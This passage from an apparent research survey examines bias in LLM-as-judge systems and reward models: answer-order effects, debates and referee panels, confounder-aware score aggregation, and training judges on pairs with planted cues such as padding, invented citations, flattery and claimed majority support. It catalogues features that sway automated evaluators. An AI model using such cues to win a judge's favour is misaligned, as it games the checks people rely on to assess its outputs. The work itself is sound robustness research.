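| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.312 | 0.355 | 0.174 | 0.172 |

When GPT-4o wrote an explanation, its average shift was smaller, but nearly all of it came from complete reversals on roughly one pair in ten. Once the judge has argued for one answer, its probability moves close to 0 or 1, so the verdict flips if the other order leads to the opposite argument. Without an explanation, the shifts were more frequent or more moderate, and averaging the two orders could still show which answer the judge slightly preferred. Llama's two squares are practically equal here, but on RewardBench the explanation raised its figure from 0.154 to 0.193.

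With both orders averaged, the explanation lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at picking the better RewardBench answer from 90.5% to 88.6%, but raised Llama's from 68.6% to 74.2%. Llama, the smaller judge, gained more from reasoning through the comparison than it lost from sharper verdicts. When GPT-4o ranked whole lists, writing out the pair verdicts first slightly lowered both its position bias and its accuracy.

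A model trained to reason at length may behave differently from one that writes a few sentences on request. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of a judge's correct verdicts that a cue or a change of order overturned. Changing the order overturned 8–10% of correct verdicts for three reasoning models from 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini) and 25% for Kimi K2, a strong model without such reasoning. Across all twelve biases, however, the share was 10–12% for the reasoning models and 12% for Kimi K2. Zhou and colleagues credit reasoning with reducing bias in general, but these figures support that claim mainly for order, and the models differ in many other ways.

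### Debates, panels and CARE

Several models can work together to judge the same pair. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines position bias, verbosity bias, the influence of a claimed majority, and the effect of requiring step-by-step reasoning in two such systems. In a debate, a judge and a critic exchange arguments over several rounds. In meta-judging, several referees give verdicts independently and another model produces the final one.

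Debate sharply amplified the biases after the first exchange, and later rounds did not undo the increase. Meta-judging was more resistant to them. Replacing one debater with a model that uses PINE, which gives the same output for either answer order, reduced the biases in debates but helped less in meta-judging. In one debate, the PINE critic led the judge to keep its verdict after the answers were swapped.

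Meta-judging can also be biased. In one example from Ma and colleagues, two referees prefer a padded answer. The meta-judge adopts their verdict when it must select one of the referees' judgments, but not when it writes its own conclusion. In another, every referee and the meta-judge prefer the same answer after the researchers add a misleading claim to the prompt.

Majority voting can strengthen a bias that judges share, even without discussion. Suppose three judges each pick the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, independently. The majority then picks it 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). If one of the three instead picks the longer answer only 30% of the time, the majority picks it 62% of the time. A panel helps with bias when its members lean in different directions, which may be one reason why Verga and colleagues (2024), whom Soumik cites, found panels of diverse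 models more reliable.

*CARE*, short for confounder-aware aggregation (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), combines judges' scores with a statistical model of the irrelevant factors that influence several judges at once, instead of averaging the scores. Suppose two judges compare two answers whose true quality differs by q and whose length differs by z. The first judge's score difference is q + z, and the second's is q + 3z. If these are 0.5 and 1.5, the average of 1.0 favours the longer answer, but solving the two equations gives z = 0.5 and q = 0, so the answers are equally good. The weights are known in this example, but a real method has to estimate them from many verdicts. Such an approach can correct a shared bias only if the judges react to it with different strength, because a preference they all share equally looks the same as quality. It also needs something outside the scores, such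 as an assumption or a few human labels, to establish which factor is quality.

### Training a judge on planted cues

Zhou and colleagues trained judges to resist twelve biases, including length, citations, attractive formatting, confident wording, flattery, emotional tone, claims of majority support and answer order. They started with public data that paired a better answer with a worse one. For biases that concern the answer itself, GPT-4o wrote another worse answer to the same question, which contained a subtle error and prominently displayed the feature meant to sway the judge. For claims of majority support and answer order, the researchers changed the prompt or the arrangement of the answers. GPT-4o then checked that the original better answer was still better, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% of items that failed.

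Judges that write their verdicts trained in two stages. They first learned to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning from about 100 examples per bias. They then trained by reinforcement learning, writing four judgments of each pair and becoming more likely to produce the ones with higher rewards. A correct verdict earned 1 point, a wrong one earned 0, and an answer in the wrong format lost half a point.

Reward models learned from a different objective. With s⁺ as the score of the better answer, s⁻ that of the ordinary worse answer and c₁, c₂ and so on those of the worse answers with cues, training minimised

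−log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s⁻/τ) + e^(c₁/τ) + e^(c₂/τ) + …) ], with τ = 0.5.

Suppose the better answer scores 2, the ordinary worse answer scores 1, and one worse answer with an invented citation also scores 2. The fraction is then 0.47. Lowering the cited answer's score to 1 raises the fraction to 0.79, so training pushes the model to stop rewarding the citation.

The test used 4,504 pairs from another preference collection, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the answers instead of GPT-4o. The table compares each judge with a version trained only on ordinary pairs. On JudgeBench, the judge that writes verdicts counts as agreeing on a pair only if it gives the right verdict in both answer orders.

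| Judge and training | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, pairs with a cue | Correct verdicts overturned | JudgeBench agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary pairs | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairs with cues | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B reward model, ordinary pairs | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% | 60.9% |
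| Qwen2.5-7B reward model, pairs with cues | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model, ordinary pairs | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model, pairs with cues | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% | 56.6% |

Training cut the share of overturned verdicts by nearly half for the judge that writes verdicts and by about two thirds for the reward models. Imitating GPT-4o's reasoning had little effect by itself (26.4%, against 26.9% for the untrained judge). Most of the reduction came from reinforcement learning on pairs with cues. The trained 7-billion-parameter judge was about as hard to mislead as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (10.2%) but less accurate on the original pairs (72% against 84%).

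Training seems to have overcorrected the judges' biases. A judge that ignored the cues would be about equally accurate with and without them, but all three trained judges were 5 to 6.5 points more accurate when a cue was present. For the Qwen judge that writes verdicts, the cues changed roughly 8 verdicts in 100 from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right. Most of the cues in the test favour the worse answer, so a judge that had learned to mark down answers with citations or confident wording would produce this pattern. The training data encourage this because GPT-4o always put the cue on an answer with an error. Part of the increase may also come from how the researchers selected the test pairs. They kept rewritten pairs only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the better answer, which probably made them easier.

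Testing the trained judges with cues on the better answer would show whether they now penalise those cues, as it did for the 2026 judges that penalise citations. The original test puts the cue on the better answer only for gender and race, where the cue is an identity note. Zhou and colleagues report a single total for all twelve biases after training, so an individual bias may have become worse while the total improved.

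Training on cues also seems to have made the judges somewhat worse at checking answers. Agreement on JudgeBench was 2.6 to 4 points lower than after training on ordinary pairs. Each drop is small for a benchmark of 350 pairs, but all three judges had one. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed, and both reward models improved on RM-Bench, which tests resistance to style. When Zhou and colleagues used as many pairs with cues as ordinary pairs, instead of a quarter as many, the share of overturned verdicts stayed at about 11%, but agreement on RMB, a benchmark for reward models, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

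### Rewarding verdicts that survive a swap

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also trains judges by reinforcement learning, but it rewards verdicts that hold when the two answers are swapped. If a judge earns a point only when it picks the right answer in both orders, one that always chooses the first answer earns nothing. With an ordinary reward for each correct verdict, it would earn half a point on average, nearly as much as a judge that ignores order and is right 60% of the time.

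This reward acts directly on position bias but does little against other biases, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer gives the same verdict in either order. Frohmann and colleagues applied a related idea to lists by penalising Qwen3-4B when its scores changed with the order of the items.

### Biases that were not part of the training

A developer cannot list every irrelevant feature that might sway a judge, so a trained judge should also resist types of cue that were not in its training data. Zhou and colleagues did not test this, because they trained and tested on the same twelve types. The gains did carry over to other questions and to cues written by another model.

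A comparison with an older training set, OffsetBias, suggests that training helps mainly against the specific cues it includes. OffsetBias contains worse answers that look good despite serious errors, but it does not target each of the twelve biases. When Zhou and colleagues added it to the training of the Qwen reward model, the share of overturned verdicts fell only from 33.3% to 29.6%. Adding their own pairs with cues, with the same training objective, lowered it to 14.4%.

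A direct test would train a judge to resist eleven of the twelve biases, measure the remaining one, and repeat this with each bias held out. The feature that triggers the held-out bias would have to appear on the better answer as often as on the worse one. Otherwise a judge that had learned to penalize any conspicuous feature would seem to have learned to ignore this one.
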